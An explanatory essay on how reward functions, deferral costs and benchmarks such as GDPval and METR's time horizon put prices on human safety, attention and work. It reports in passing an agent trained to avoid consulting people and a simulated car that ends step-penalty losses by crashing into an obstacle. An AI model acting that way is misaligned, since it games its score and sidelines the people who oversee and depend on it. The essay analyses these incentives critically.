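Only one of the nine functions was stricter. The other seven gave a higher score to crashing halfway than to staying parked, though one of them was for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by real safety standards. The function published with CARLA, a driving simulator that several of the other papers used, gives one point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for a total wreck. That penalty equals the points lost by stopping two hundredths of a millimetre short. A crash also ends the trip, so the car still does better to arrive. On a 1 km route, it earns 1,003 points for arriving, 501 for crashing halfway and none for staying parked.

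The strictest function, which was for steering through crowds, had an indifference point of about one crash per kilometre. Knox and colleagues compared this with the rate of police-reported crashes among US drivers aged 16 and 17, multiplied by 37 to allow for drunkenness. Even the strictest function would score driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the resulting estimate for drunk drivers of that age. (The appendix prints −515.71 as the score for a crash under this function, but that seems to be a slip, since the function itself gives about −2,342 and only this figure leads to the published result.) The comparison is rough, because the route lengths are partly guesses and many small bumps are never reported to the police, but such errors could hardly explain a factor of 2,000.

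These crash penalties are very weak evidence of how much the researchers valued human life. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the terms by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably in a simulator, where crashes hurt nobody. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that a written reward function is only evidence of what its designer wants, and that others should interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. The penalties still matter, because a system that gets better at maximising its score will act on the written numbers, whatever the designer meant by them.

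### Why not simply raise the penalty?

A practical reason to keep crash penalties low is that a system crashes constantly when it starts learning. If it crashes once per kilometre under the one-point-per-kilometre reward, it loses a net 99 points per kilometre and may correctly learn never to move. It then gets no practice and never becomes good enough to gain points by driving. With a penalty of half a point, it would gain a net half point per kilometre and keep practising.

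Knox and colleagues reply that this confuses the goal with a teaching aid. Developers can start with a system that already drives fairly well, perhaps because it has learned from human drivers. Or they can decide what penalty they believe is right, start training with a much smaller one, and raise it to the true value as the driving improves. This is a good answer in principle, but they did not train a car this way to show that it works, and they leave that demonstration to future research.

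They also warn about terms that designers leave out, since a reward for progress with no term for the passengers' experience puts no penalty on violent braking. One remedy they suggest is to express every term in money, partly by asking what people would pay for each outcome. If a kilometre of progress is worth a dollar, the crash penalty in the first example equals 100 dollars. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at 11.6 million dollars in 2020, so a fatal crash would need a penalty of 11.6 million points. Using money makes such mistakes easy to see, but it brings back the problem that rich people can pay more than poor people for the same thing.

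### Driving rewards since the audit

Later researchers have mostly kept the same design. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most driving rewards added their terms together without weights, and that others used weights often tuned by hand. Many subtracted the same amount for every collision, so a gentle bump received the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still describes a weighted sum as typical, and *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) reports that most earlier research relied on expert knowledge to set the weights. In *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (2026), the designers prioritized avoiding collisions but still tuned the weights over repeated training runs.

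Some newer rewards do distinguish between victims. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The larger penalty for hitting someone unprotected by a car is reasonable, but ranking the victims sensibly doesn't make the size of the penalties sensible. If we consider only these end-of-trip rewards and count staying parked as zero, driving breaks even when three trips in eight arrive safely and the other five hit a pedestrian or cyclist. Other terms in the reward, or a separate limit on risk, could change that result a great deal.

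Sometimes the size of a penalty is hard to interpret without knowing how often it applies. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a base penalty of 5 for a collision and a penalty of 3.5 for unnecessary idling. If the idling penalty applied once per trip, it would be smaller than the collision penalty, but if it applied at every step, two steps of idling would add up to 7, more than a collision.

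Abouelazm and colleagues propose replacing weights with rulebooks, which rank rules by priority. This avoids arbitrary numbers, but a strict ranking still implies how much safety is worth relative to progress. If avoiding crashes always comes before making progress, no amount of progress can justify any extra risk. They also call for automatic tests of reward functions, since the only existing method they found was Knox and colleagues' set of manual checks. They did not calculate indifference points, so their review doesn't show whether newer reward functions weigh crashes any better.

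### A fee for consulting a person

Driving rewards put a price on people's safety. In learning to defer, developers put a price on asking for their help. The system learns both how to answer and when to pass a case to an expert, who may be a person or a larger AI model. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, set out the usual objective. If the system answers by itself, it loses 1 point for a wrong answer and nothing for a right one. If it passes the case on, it pays a deferral cost:

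c = α × (1 if the expert is wrong, 0 if right) + β

Here α is the penalty for an expert's mistake and β is the penalty for each consultation. Suppose α is 1, and for a certain kind of X-ray the model is wrong 12 percent of the time and a radiologist 5 percent.

| Fee β | Expected cost if the model answers | Expected cost if the radiologist answers | Who answers | Errors per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
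| 0 | 0.12 | 0.05 | Radiologist | 5 |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.10 | Radiologist | 5 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 | Model | 12 |

The system is indifferent between consulting the radiologist and deciding alone when the fee is 0.07. With a fee of 0.10, it accepts seven extra errors in every 100 cases to save 100 consultations. If a consultation costs 15 dollars of the radiologist's time, a fee of 0.10 implies that an error costs 150 dollars. That might be about right for a blurred image that someone will retake anyway, but it is absurdly low for a missed tumour.

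If α were 2, a radiologist's mistake would count twice as much as the same mistake by the model. With a fee of 0.05, the expected cost of asking the radiologist would rise to 0.15, so the model would keep the case. A hospital might have a reason for this weighting, such as legal liability, but an error does not harm the patient more when a human makes it.

Papers on learning to defer say little about how to choose the fee. Mao and colleagues note that several earlier papers used only the expert's error, which sets the fee to zero. In the more general formula, β covers the expert's "inference cost", a term for the cost of running a model. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) gives radiologists and large pre-trained models as examples of experts, and says the cost may represent prediction quality, delay or other aspects of computation. It states that the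 core goal of deferral is to limit unnecessary use of experts, but leaves the fee out of its analysis for simplicity. Both papers are about the mathematics of learning, for which the size of the fee hardly matters, so anyone who uses the methods in a hospital has to choose the fee themselves.

Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*, show how much a system's use of experts can depend on the fee for consulting them. Their system forecasts a quantity that changes over time and can use an outside expert's forecast instead, for a fee. When they raised the fee step by step on one dataset, the share of forecasts that came from experts fell from 100 percent to 0.

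A fee of zero isn't a safe default. If the model is wrong 12 percent of the time and the radiologist 11.9 percent, a system with no fee sends her every case, though she prevents only one error per 1,000 readings. She would soon have no time for the X-rays where she could help most. One way to set the fee is to consider what else she could do with the time. If a reading elsewhere would prevent 0.08 errors on average, β should be 0.08, and the model should keep a case on which she would prevent only 0.07. As with the clinic's nurses, a high fee then reflects how useful her time is elsewhere.

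In Mathews v. Eldridge, the U.S. Supreme Court weighed mistakes against expense in much the same way. But Eldridge also wanted to be heard, and the deferral cost has no term for that. It includes the expert's time and the errors, so when a patient wants to talk to a radiologist, the conversation counts as a benefit only if it changes the diagnosis.

### Penalties for troubling the user

Language models that act as agents can search files, use software and carry out long tasks, and they often have to ask users for their preferences. Researchers have started to use reward functions that penalize agents for asking.

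In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained an agent by rewarding it for completing the task, asking good questions and following the user's preferences about how to communicate. Another language model played the user and judged how much effort each question took. The agent gained 0.05 points if all its questions were low-effort, meaning the simulated user could answer them from the full task description, which the agent had not seen. It lost 0.1 for each medium-effort question, which the simulated user thought about but could not answer, and 0.5 for each high-effort question, which would require work such as reading through code.

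If completing the task earns one point, these numbers make a high-effort question worth asking only if it raises the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. A user who could raise that chance from 40 to 80 percent with ten minutes of reading might gladly do so, but the agent would score better by guessing. The evaluation partly allows for this by also counting a session as high-effort when the agent gets a vague task wrong without asking anything.

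In tests with simulated users, the agent had to find which parts of a program needed changing. During training, its accuracy score rose from 39 to 56, and the share of sessions with only low-effort questions rose from 44 to 76 percent. When Sun and colleagues removed the part of the reward about questions, that share fell to 38 percent and accuracy fell to 53. Even with the penalties, the agent went from an average of 0.5 questions per session to 1.2, mostly easy ones, and it still asked much less often when the instructions were precise.

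They then recruited 33 people with programming experience to try three agents on real software problems. The trained agent asked questions in 98 percent of sessions, and people said the number of questions was about right in 79 percent. They rated it 3.75 overall, compared with 3.45 for the same model before training and 3.79 for OpenAI's GPT-5, which solved more of the problems. But the trained agent asked more high-effort questions than the other two, and some people complained of generic or excessive questions. Evidently, the simulated users did not reliably reflect what real people find tiring.

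Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, first tried a simpler penalty. With R for the task reward, U for the number of times the agent involves the user, and w for the price of each time, the agent maximised

R − wU

Raising w made the agent turn to the user less often, but it also hurt the agent's performance, because the agent explored less and never learned which questions were useful. Yao and colleagues therefore set w to zero. They trained the agent on examples of good planning and note-keeping, and added narrower penalties, including one for turning to the user twice in a row without looking for information in between.

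They tested the method on three puzzle-like tasks. In one, where the agent had to work out a hidden rule, a small model trained this way involved the user in 21 percent of its actions and scored 0.69, compared with 38 percent and 0.53 for a model trained with an earlier method. Leaving out the penalties gave a slightly higher score, 0.72, but raised user involvement to 38 percent. On the other two tasks, leaving them out lowered the score and raised user involvement.

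Software played the user in these tests, and in the hidden-rule task it followed fixed rules. Yao and colleagues treat less user involvement as a sign of higher satisfaction, which is plausible for a puzzle. However, the agent involved the user in these tasks by submitting an answer for the user to check. It's good for an agent to think before it submits, but outside a puzzle, some users would want to check more often.

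### Interruption budgets

In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues separate the number of questions from their quality. An interruption budget sets the maximum number of questions an agent may ask. They also calculate an attention cost A, in which each question costs 1 unit, plus up to 1 for being hard to read and up to 1 for being avoidable, for example because the agent could have looked up the answer. They combine this with the task reward R:

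utility = R − λA

Here λ is the amount of task reward a user would give up to avoid one unit of attention cost. At λ = 0.03, their illustrative value, a clear and necessary question is worth asking if it raises the chance of success by more than 3 percentage points, and the worst possible question would have to raise it by more than 9. Sun and colleagues' penalty for a high-effort question is over five times that maximum. The two scales measure somewhat different things, but the gap shows that researchers don't agree on what a user's attention is worth.

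The experiments covered eight language models and four kinds of customer service, with simulated users who said what they wanted only when asked. The percentages compare each budget with unlimited questions.

| Questions allowed | Attention cost saved | Task reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

Agents earned much of the reward in the third column without asking anything, so that column makes the loss from a budget look small. The last column counts only the extra reward from questions, and a budget of one question loses half of it. A budget of three questions is as good as no limit when λ is about 0.02. Users who would give up more than two points of reward out of 100 to avoid one unit of attention cost are better off with the budget, and users who would give up less are better off without it. Zhang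 and colleagues don't know which λ real users have, so they report reward and attention cost separately and let readers choose.

To check the attention cost against human judgment, two professional annotators compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. Excluding ties, they found the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring 75 percent of the time. Avoidable questions accounted for most of this, and difficult wording mattered much less. This is better evidence than a simulated user's opinion, but it comes from two people who read 120 pairs of transcripts and did not answer the questions themselves.

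Models also differed in how much they gained by asking questions. On telephone and internet support tasks with no question budget, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points of reward, while the much newer GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. A fixed penalty per question therefore affects models very differently, depending on how much they gain from each question. With λ at 0.03, the three most efficient models did best with a budget of two or three questions, and the other five did best with one.

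### Charges for steps, length and delay

A step penalty subtracts a small amount at each moment until the task is finished, which favors finishing quickly. One driving reward in Knox and colleagues' audit subtracts 0.1 points every tenth of a second and 10 points for a collision, so ten seconds of waiting loses as many points as a crash. Abouelazm and colleagues describe how a car waiting behind an obstacle keeps losing points, but can stop the losses by driving into it, which incurs a single penalty and ends the trip.

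A length penalty subtracts points from a language model's reward for each token, a word or piece of a word, that it produces. Suppose the model loses 0.0001 points per token and earns 1 point for a correct answer. Another 500 tokens of reasoning lose it 0.05 points, so they are worth producing only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 5 percentage points. If the user reads those tokens, the penalty saves the user time. If they are hidden reasoning, it saves the company money on computing, and the user gains only a faster reply. Developers can also use narrower penalties. Yao and colleagues penalise an agent that fails after using up its token allowance on thinking before it has taken enough turns with the user or the task.

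A latency penalty subtracts points for each second until the result arrives. This is a sensible way to value the time of someone who is waiting, but if the clock keeps running while the agent waits for a person to reply, it also penalizes the agent for consulting people who reply slowly. At 0.001 points per second, the agent loses 0.01 points for asking a question of someone who answers in 10 seconds, and 0.12 points for asking the same question of someone who types slowly and needs two minutes. An agent that can predict reply times would learn to consult the slow typist less, even if the slow typist's answers are just as good and the delay bothers nobody. Developers could avoid this by stopping the clock while the agent waits for a reply.

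### Whose time has a price

Penalising an agent for asking questions can protect people from pointless ones, which the annotators in Zhang and colleagues' study disliked. A company that set no penalty would be treating its customers' attention as worthless. But the same penalties also train a system to avoid consulting people. In an online shopping test, the simulated shoppers had an average of about seven requirements that they mentioned only if asked, and even agents with no limit on questions discovered just 31 percent of them. Those agents needed to ask more questions, or at least better ones, so a larger penalty per question would have been the wrong response. Sun and colleagues themselves warn that too much optimisation for efficiency may reduce users' control and that human oversight should remain.

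A plain count of interruptions gives every question the same weight, whatever its purpose. If an agent asks for an order number that it could have looked up, the user loses time and gains nothing. If it asks whether to cancel a non-refundable flight, the question takes just as long to answer, but it leaves the decision with the person who would lose the fare if the agent made a mistake. Zhang and colleagues partly recognise this difference, because confirmations that the company's own rules require don't count towards the budget.

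Most of these objectives assign a value to the time of someone the developer already has in mind, such as a passenger, a user or an expert, but often have no term for other people's time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* defines efficiency in driving as finishing without unnecessary delay or excessive caution. Suppose an old man who wants to cross the road is in as much of a hurry as the only passenger in an approaching car. If the car waits 20 seconds for him to cross, a step penalty lowers its score. If he waits 20 seconds at the kerb for the car to pass, his delay doesn't affect the score unless the designer has added a term for pedestrians' time.

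## What do benchmarks assume when they compare AI with people on speed and cost?

Designers choose what to measure partly based on what their field values. Published papers give some evidence of those values, because researchers write them to persuade reviewers that the work was worth doing.

### What AI researchers say they value

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), by Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, examines the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and noted every quality presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96 percent of the papers and efficiency in 84 percent. Only 15 percent gave even a partial argument that the project met a societal need, and 68 percent mentioned no such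 need. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

Two people independently annotated 40 percent of the papers. They agreed on 87 percent of their decisions about values, but this overstates their reliability, because most values are absent from most sentences and even careless annotators would often agree. Agreement corrected for chance was moderate, at 0.45 on a scale where 0 is guesswork and 1 is perfect agreement. The 84 percent figure is therefore uncertain, but the gap between 84 and 15 percent is too wide for inconsistent annotation to explain.

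Efficiency in these papers was mostly about machines. A method was efficient if it needed less data, memory, energy or computing time, or fewer labelled examples. Researchers usually wanted this so they could build something bigger, since only 15 percent of the papers that valued efficiency also valued needing few resources. Only the labelled examples directly involve people, who usually have to do the labelling. Quoting the 84 percent as proof that AI researchers see human time as a cost is therefore a misreading.

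The papers also predate chatbots. Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, used software to look for ten values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Efficiency was prominent in fields such as operating systems and computer architecture, while abstracts in AI fields such as computer vision put more emphasis on performance, generalizability and novelty. *Research Borderlands* (2025), which reuses the ten values, defines efficiency as getting a result with minimal time, money, data, memory or computing power. An hour of somebody's work would fit that definition, but neither study counted how often researchers meant that kind of time, so we have to look at tests in which people take part.

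### Three uses for a human figure

Suppose a translator spends two hours on a contract, makes three errors and charges 80 dollars. A benchmark designer could use the two hours as a sign of how hard the contract is, the three errors as a score for an AI system to beat, or the 80 dollars as a cost for it to undercut.

If translators' pay halved, the first two comparisons would stay the same, because the contract would be just as hard and the error count would still be three. In the third, the AI system's cost advantage would halve, though neither the system nor the translator had changed, because only that comparison prices people's work.

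When a benchmark compares a model with people, the result can depend on how the test is set up. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) gives the example of X-rays. A doctor usually records a diagnosis as yes or no, while a model gives a degree of confidence, so which scores better can depend on the cut-off someone chooses for the model. Some researchers try to make the conditions more equal, for example by giving the algorithm less time to look at an image or giving people a fixed list of answers. These choices can also change the score, and a time limit makes speed part of what may look like a test of accuracy.

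### Human time as a measure of difficulty

The best-known measure based on human time is the time horizon, which the AI testing organisation METR publishes. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains the calculation. Researchers record how long skilled people take to complete each task, then estimate how a model's chance of success changes as that time increases. The model's time horizon is the human completion time at which its chance of success is 50 percent.

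On METR's original chart, time horizons doubled every four months. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks that would take people far longer and others that are more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, though models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

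The horizon calculation includes neither the AI's own speed nor anyone's pay. A model that needed three days for a ten-hour task would have the same horizon as one that needed ten minutes, as long as both finished within the limits of the test.

METR's time horizons depend on which people it timed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that METR uses the average time of the successful human attempts and treats it as exact. Taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and an error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changes by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because if every tester had taken twice as long, every horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. The trend is therefore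 more trustworthy than the horizons' lengths in hours.

METR's time-horizon chart is not enough to predict job losses without a good deal of other information, though many readers use it that way. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers and businesspeople share the chart online, often suggesting that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. They may be right, but to judge that, an employer would need to know what the model costs to run, what the worker earns, how long it takes to find out which half of the attempts failed, and how much of the job has checkable answers. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful.

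### GDPval and the price of an expert

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses human figures in all three ways. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including accountants, lawyers, nurses and film editors. The researchers chose nine large sectors of the US economy and, within each, the five mainly digital occupations that account for the most pay. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Because the occupations were chosen by pay, unpaid work such as looking after a parent full time could not have qualified.

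For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared the AI's work with a human professional's without being told which was which, though they could sometimes guess, for instance because Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, did as well as the professional or better in 47.6 percent of comparisons. Much stronger models have since replaced all those in the study, but its cost comparison is still worth examining in detail.

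The professionals took an average of 404 minutes per task. Patwardhan and colleagues multiplied the hours by the median wage in each occupation to get an average cost of $361. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes and cost about 76 cents. Dividing the professionals' figures by GPT-5's makes GPT-5 90 times as fast and 474 times as cheap.

Those ratios assume that the customer uses whatever the model produces. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore added a more realistic procedure, in which an expert tries the model, checks the result, and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough:

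expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the model's time, R is the time an expert needs to check the result, w is the chance that the result is good enough, and H is the time the task takes by hand. Checking took 109 minutes on average, and GPT-5's w was 0.39. That gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, compared with 404 by hand.

| Model | w | Times as fast, unchecked | Times as fast, checked | Times as cheap, unchecked | Times as cheap, checked |
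|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 5,172 | 0.90 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1,265 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 480 | 1.13 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 474 | 1.18 |

The ratios that leave out checking time put the models in exactly the wrong order. GPT-4o looks best because it was quick and cheap to run, but an expert who used it and checked its work would have lost time. The expert spends 109 minutes checking each result and saves 404 minutes only when the result is good enough, so the procedure saves time only if w, the share of results that are good enough, is above about 28 percent.

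An expert can also keep trying the model until its output is good enough. This raises GPT-5's ratios to 1.39 for time and 1.63 for cost, and makes GPT-4o's even worse.

### What the expert's price leaves out

Some omissions make people look cheaper than they are. The $361 covers wages but not pensions or office space, and Patwardhan and colleagues say the median wage probably understates what such experienced people charge. They also assume the professional's work is always acceptable and nobody checks it. If a supervisor also spent 109 minutes checking each human version, GPT-5's time advantage would rise from 1.12 to 1.20.

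The rule about redoing the work also tends to overstate the time and cost of using the AI. Other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost and most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. In practice, someone would often correct such a draft instead of starting again.

Other omissions favour the AI. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their figures leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. The same experts rated about 3 percent of GPT-5's losing attempts, or at most about 2 percent of all its attempts, as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a false diagnosis. If the people checking the work missed one in ten of these, and professionals never made such mistakes, about one task in 550 would go out with a catastrophic error. Trying GPT-5 first saves about 54 dollars per task, so the saving would disappear if each such error cost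 more than about 30,000 dollars.

The formula also leaves out the time it takes someone to write the instructions. GDPval's instructions contain everything the model needs to know, whereas people at work often have to find out what a client wants. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to 42 percent of their usual length. The benchmark excludes tasks that depend on talking to other people.

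The comparison counts the expert's pay and time only as costs, which is consistent with the middle form of the charge. It leaves out anything the expert gets from the work, such as practice or a client's trust. But it gives a lot of weight to human judgment and effort, because a person decides whether each result is good enough and redoes the task when it isn't. Checking and redoing account for the whole fall from 90 to 1.12, so a company that quotes only the 90 leaves out the work that people still do.

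### Economic value per joule

Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, use the 220 GDPval tasks for a newer ratio. They ask how much economic value an AI system produces for the energy it uses:

net value per joule = (value of the output − cost of running the AI) ÷ energy used

If an AI judge finds the system's work at least as good as the expert's, the output counts as worth the expert's hours multiplied by the median wage, and otherwise it counts as worth nothing. The most productive of five models, GLM 5.2, produced $72.27 of net value per task, using about as much energy as a laptop uses in four hours. The smaller Gemma 4 31B produced 56 percent as much value with 23 percent of the energy, or about 2.5 times the value per joule.

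This helps avoid running a large model, or extra processors, for little gain. In one comparison, eight processors used 3.2 times the energy of one and finished only 22 percent sooner.

This definition of value has odd consequences, though. It treats the expert's pay as both the value and the cost of the work, so the expert's own net value is always zero. An AI system that equals the expert has positive net value whenever it costs less than the expert's pay. If the expert works faster, the same document is worth less. Zeinali and colleagues repeated the comparison with experts who had used AI. These experts took about 23 percent less time, and GLM 5.2 equalled them only about half as often as before. Its net value per joule fell by 70 percent. Part of that fall reflects a higher standard, but part arises only because the experts needed fewer hours.

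The study also reports that GLM 5.2 saved 98 minutes (1.64 hours) of expert time per task. That figure doesn't subtract time for checking, and GDPval's experts needed an average of 109 minutes to check a result. The two averages use different weights, so the comparison is rough, but if a person had to check every result at that pace, there might be no saving left.

### Testing people and AI together

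Some researchers think the basic problem is comparing AI with people at all. In 2025, the economists Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson argued for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI systems solve tasks together. They suggested randomised trials to find out what each part of the team contributes, and permanent public competitions between teams.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*. They say most benchmarks follow a "replacement paradigm", in which researchers consider a problem solved once AI alone beats people at it. They would also measure what happens to the person, including how much they learn, how hard the work is on them, whether they trust the AI to the right degree, and whether they feel in control.

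They argue that the best system on its own may not be the best partner. They cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, which found that making an AI system as accurate as possible can lower the human-AI team's performance, because people can't predict when the system will be wrong. Suppose a clerk has 100 forms to process, of which 20 are handwritten. System X reads 90 correctly, and its mistakes are scattered at random. System Y reads all 80 printed forms correctly but only 5 of the handwritten ones, for a total of 85. X is more accurate on its own, but the clerk can't tell which of its readings to check. With Y, she can take over the handwritten forms, and if she reads 18 of them correctly, the two of them get 98.

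Two recent benchmarks put people and AI together. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 322 real jobs from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. Experienced freelancers turned each job into a list of requirements. An AI system then tried the job, and if it missed an essential requirement, a freelancer told it what was wrong and it tried again.

| Model | Jobs completed alone | Jobs completed after one round of feedback |
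|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% |

Yi and colleagues admit that they never gave the AI a second attempt without feedback, so some of the improvement may come from the extra try. The freelancers also told the system which requirements it had failed, and then marked it against the same list. That is closer to marking homework than to working together. (UpBench also casts some doubt on GDPval's figures for repeated tries, which assume the same chance of success each time. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 40 percent of jobs at first, but only 23 percent of the failed jobs that it tried again, even with help.)

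UpBench still counts the person as a cost. Yi and colleagues compare AI alone, AI with human feedback and a person alone using the formula s × V − c, where s is the chance of success, V is the value of a successful job to the buyer, and c is the cost. If feedback adds $10 to the cost and 11.5 percentage points to the chance of success, it is worth buying for jobs worth more than about $87. The formula includes the freelancer's pay in c but has no term for what the freelancer gains. A test of people and AI working together can therefore show that people are useful and still support the middle form of the charge.

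In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026) gave programming problems to 45 students and recent graduates. Each participant tried two problems alone and two with an AI coding assistant, with an hour for each.

| Who worked on the problems | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.67% |
| People alone | 18.89% |
| People with AI | 31.11% |

The last two rows come from 90 attempts each, so people solved 28 problems with AI and 17 without. A difference that large would be unlikely by chance. About half the participants said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach because the AI proposed it, so the person did not always lead.

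The ranking in the table depends partly on the benchmark's design. Luo and colleagues kept only problems that AI models almost always failed, and added tedious work so that people would do badly without AI. They say the need for a human partner depends on the model, and they tested models from mid-2025. The growth METR has measured since then suggests that current models would solve many more of the problems alone. Researchers could choose harder problems each year, but then the results would always show that people are needed, regardless of how much ordinary work still needed them.

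### Why researchers still test AI alone

A joint score depends heavily on who takes part. Everyone in Luo and colleagues' study regularly used AI to write code, and people who had never done so might have gained less, or nothing. Kulveit and colleagues cite a study of creative work in which non-experts came close to experts' quality when they used AI for feedback on their own writing, while experts did worse when AI wrote the first draft. If one company's model scores higher than another's, the reason may be the model, the volunteers or how the volunteers used it. By contrast, anyone can repeat a test of AI alone with the same questions.

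Tests with people are also slow and expensive. In GDPval, comparing two pieces of work took an expert over an hour. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that researchers share the necessary facilities and use simulated people for early trials, though they accept that simulations underrepresent tiredness, emotion and the variety of real users. Sun and colleagues found that simulated users were a poor guide to what real people found tiring, which suggests that this limit is serious.

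The most important reason to test AI alone is to find out what it could do without human help. Statistics about how companies use AI arrive late, and Patwardhan and colleagues present GDPval as a way to see possible effects on work earlier. People who fear that AI will replace accountants and people who hope it will equally need to know how well it does an accountant's work. A test in which a helpful person guides an AI system would not measure the danger that it might act against its users. Other risks call for testing people and AI together. The worry about AI and biological weapons, for example, is mostly about what a person could do with AI's help.

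Kulveit and colleagues accept much of this. They would keep tests of AI alone as a quick first check, use simulated people while developers improve a design, and save tests with real people for systems close to release. They also agree that a self-driving car has to be tested by itself. But they complain that researchers often behave as if tests of AI alone were the only ones worth running.

### Do benchmarks change what developers build?

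Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that tests designed around replacement lead developers to build replacements. There is good reason to think that developers respond to benchmarks. When OpenAI's researchers saw how often graders marked GPT-5 down for formatting, they wrote instructions telling it to check the pages it produced. The share of runs with such checks rose from 15 to 97 percent, black squares disappeared from its PDF files, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. If the graders had also scored how well GPT-5 explained its work to a colleague, the researchers might have worked on that too.

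This is one small case, and it is more about what a benchmark measures than whether it compares AI with people. Birhane and colleagues found that papers often use words like "progress" to mean higher accuracy, and LaCroix and Luccioni argue that such measures influence later research. Neither study compared what developers built under different kinds of tests. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that economic models of automation seldom look at leaderboards or benchmark design.

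AI may also have improved fastest at work it can do alone because reinforcement learning is easiest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Such tasks are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks. Developers might have built much the same systems even if nobody had published a human score. An experiment could test this by giving several teams the same model and a few months to improve it, then judging some teams by what the model does alone and others by what people achieve with it. None of these researchers has run that experiment.

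## How do cost and productivity targets shape where AI is deployed?

Companies usually decide whether to use an AI system by comparing its cost with what they already pay people. GDPval's estimates of savings per task are a general version of this calculation. Buyers make the calculation for their own budgets, so they tend to leave out costs that fall on anyone else.

### The buyer's calculation

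Suppose a firm pays 6 dollars for each call an employee handles, and its employees solve 90 percent of callers' problems. An AI system costs 50 cents per call and solves 60 percent. Each unsolved problem costs the caller 20 dollars' worth of time.

| | Staff only | AI only | AI first, then staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's cost per caller | $6.00 | $0.50 | $2.90 |
| Problems left unsettled | 10% | 40% | 10% |
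| Callers' average loss | $2.00 | $8.00 | $2.00 |
| Full cost | $8.00 | $8.50 | $4.90 |

The firm compares 6 dollars per caller for staff with 50 cents for AI. With callers' time included, the full costs are 8 dollars for staff and 8.50 for AI, so replacing the staff saves the firm 5.50 per caller and costs each caller 6. Cost per settled problem gave a better picture of the two advisers, but it doesn't help here because it also leaves out callers' time. It comes to 6.67 dollars for staff and 83 cents for AI.

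Small changes reverse this result. AI becomes cheaper if an unsettled problem costs the caller less than 18.33 dollars, or if the system settles more than 62.5 percent of problems. A firm that rejected AI on last year's figures should therefore redo the comparison with current ones.

In the last column, AI tries first and passes the callers it can't help to the staff. This column is based on the staff settling 30 of the 40 problems left over from every 100, which gives the same overall result as staff alone. Even if each handover wasted another $5 of the caller's time, the full cost would be $6.90, still the lowest of the three. But a firm that looks only at its own costs prefers AI alone at $0.50 to AI backed by staff at $2.90, so it has a reason to make its staff hard to reach.

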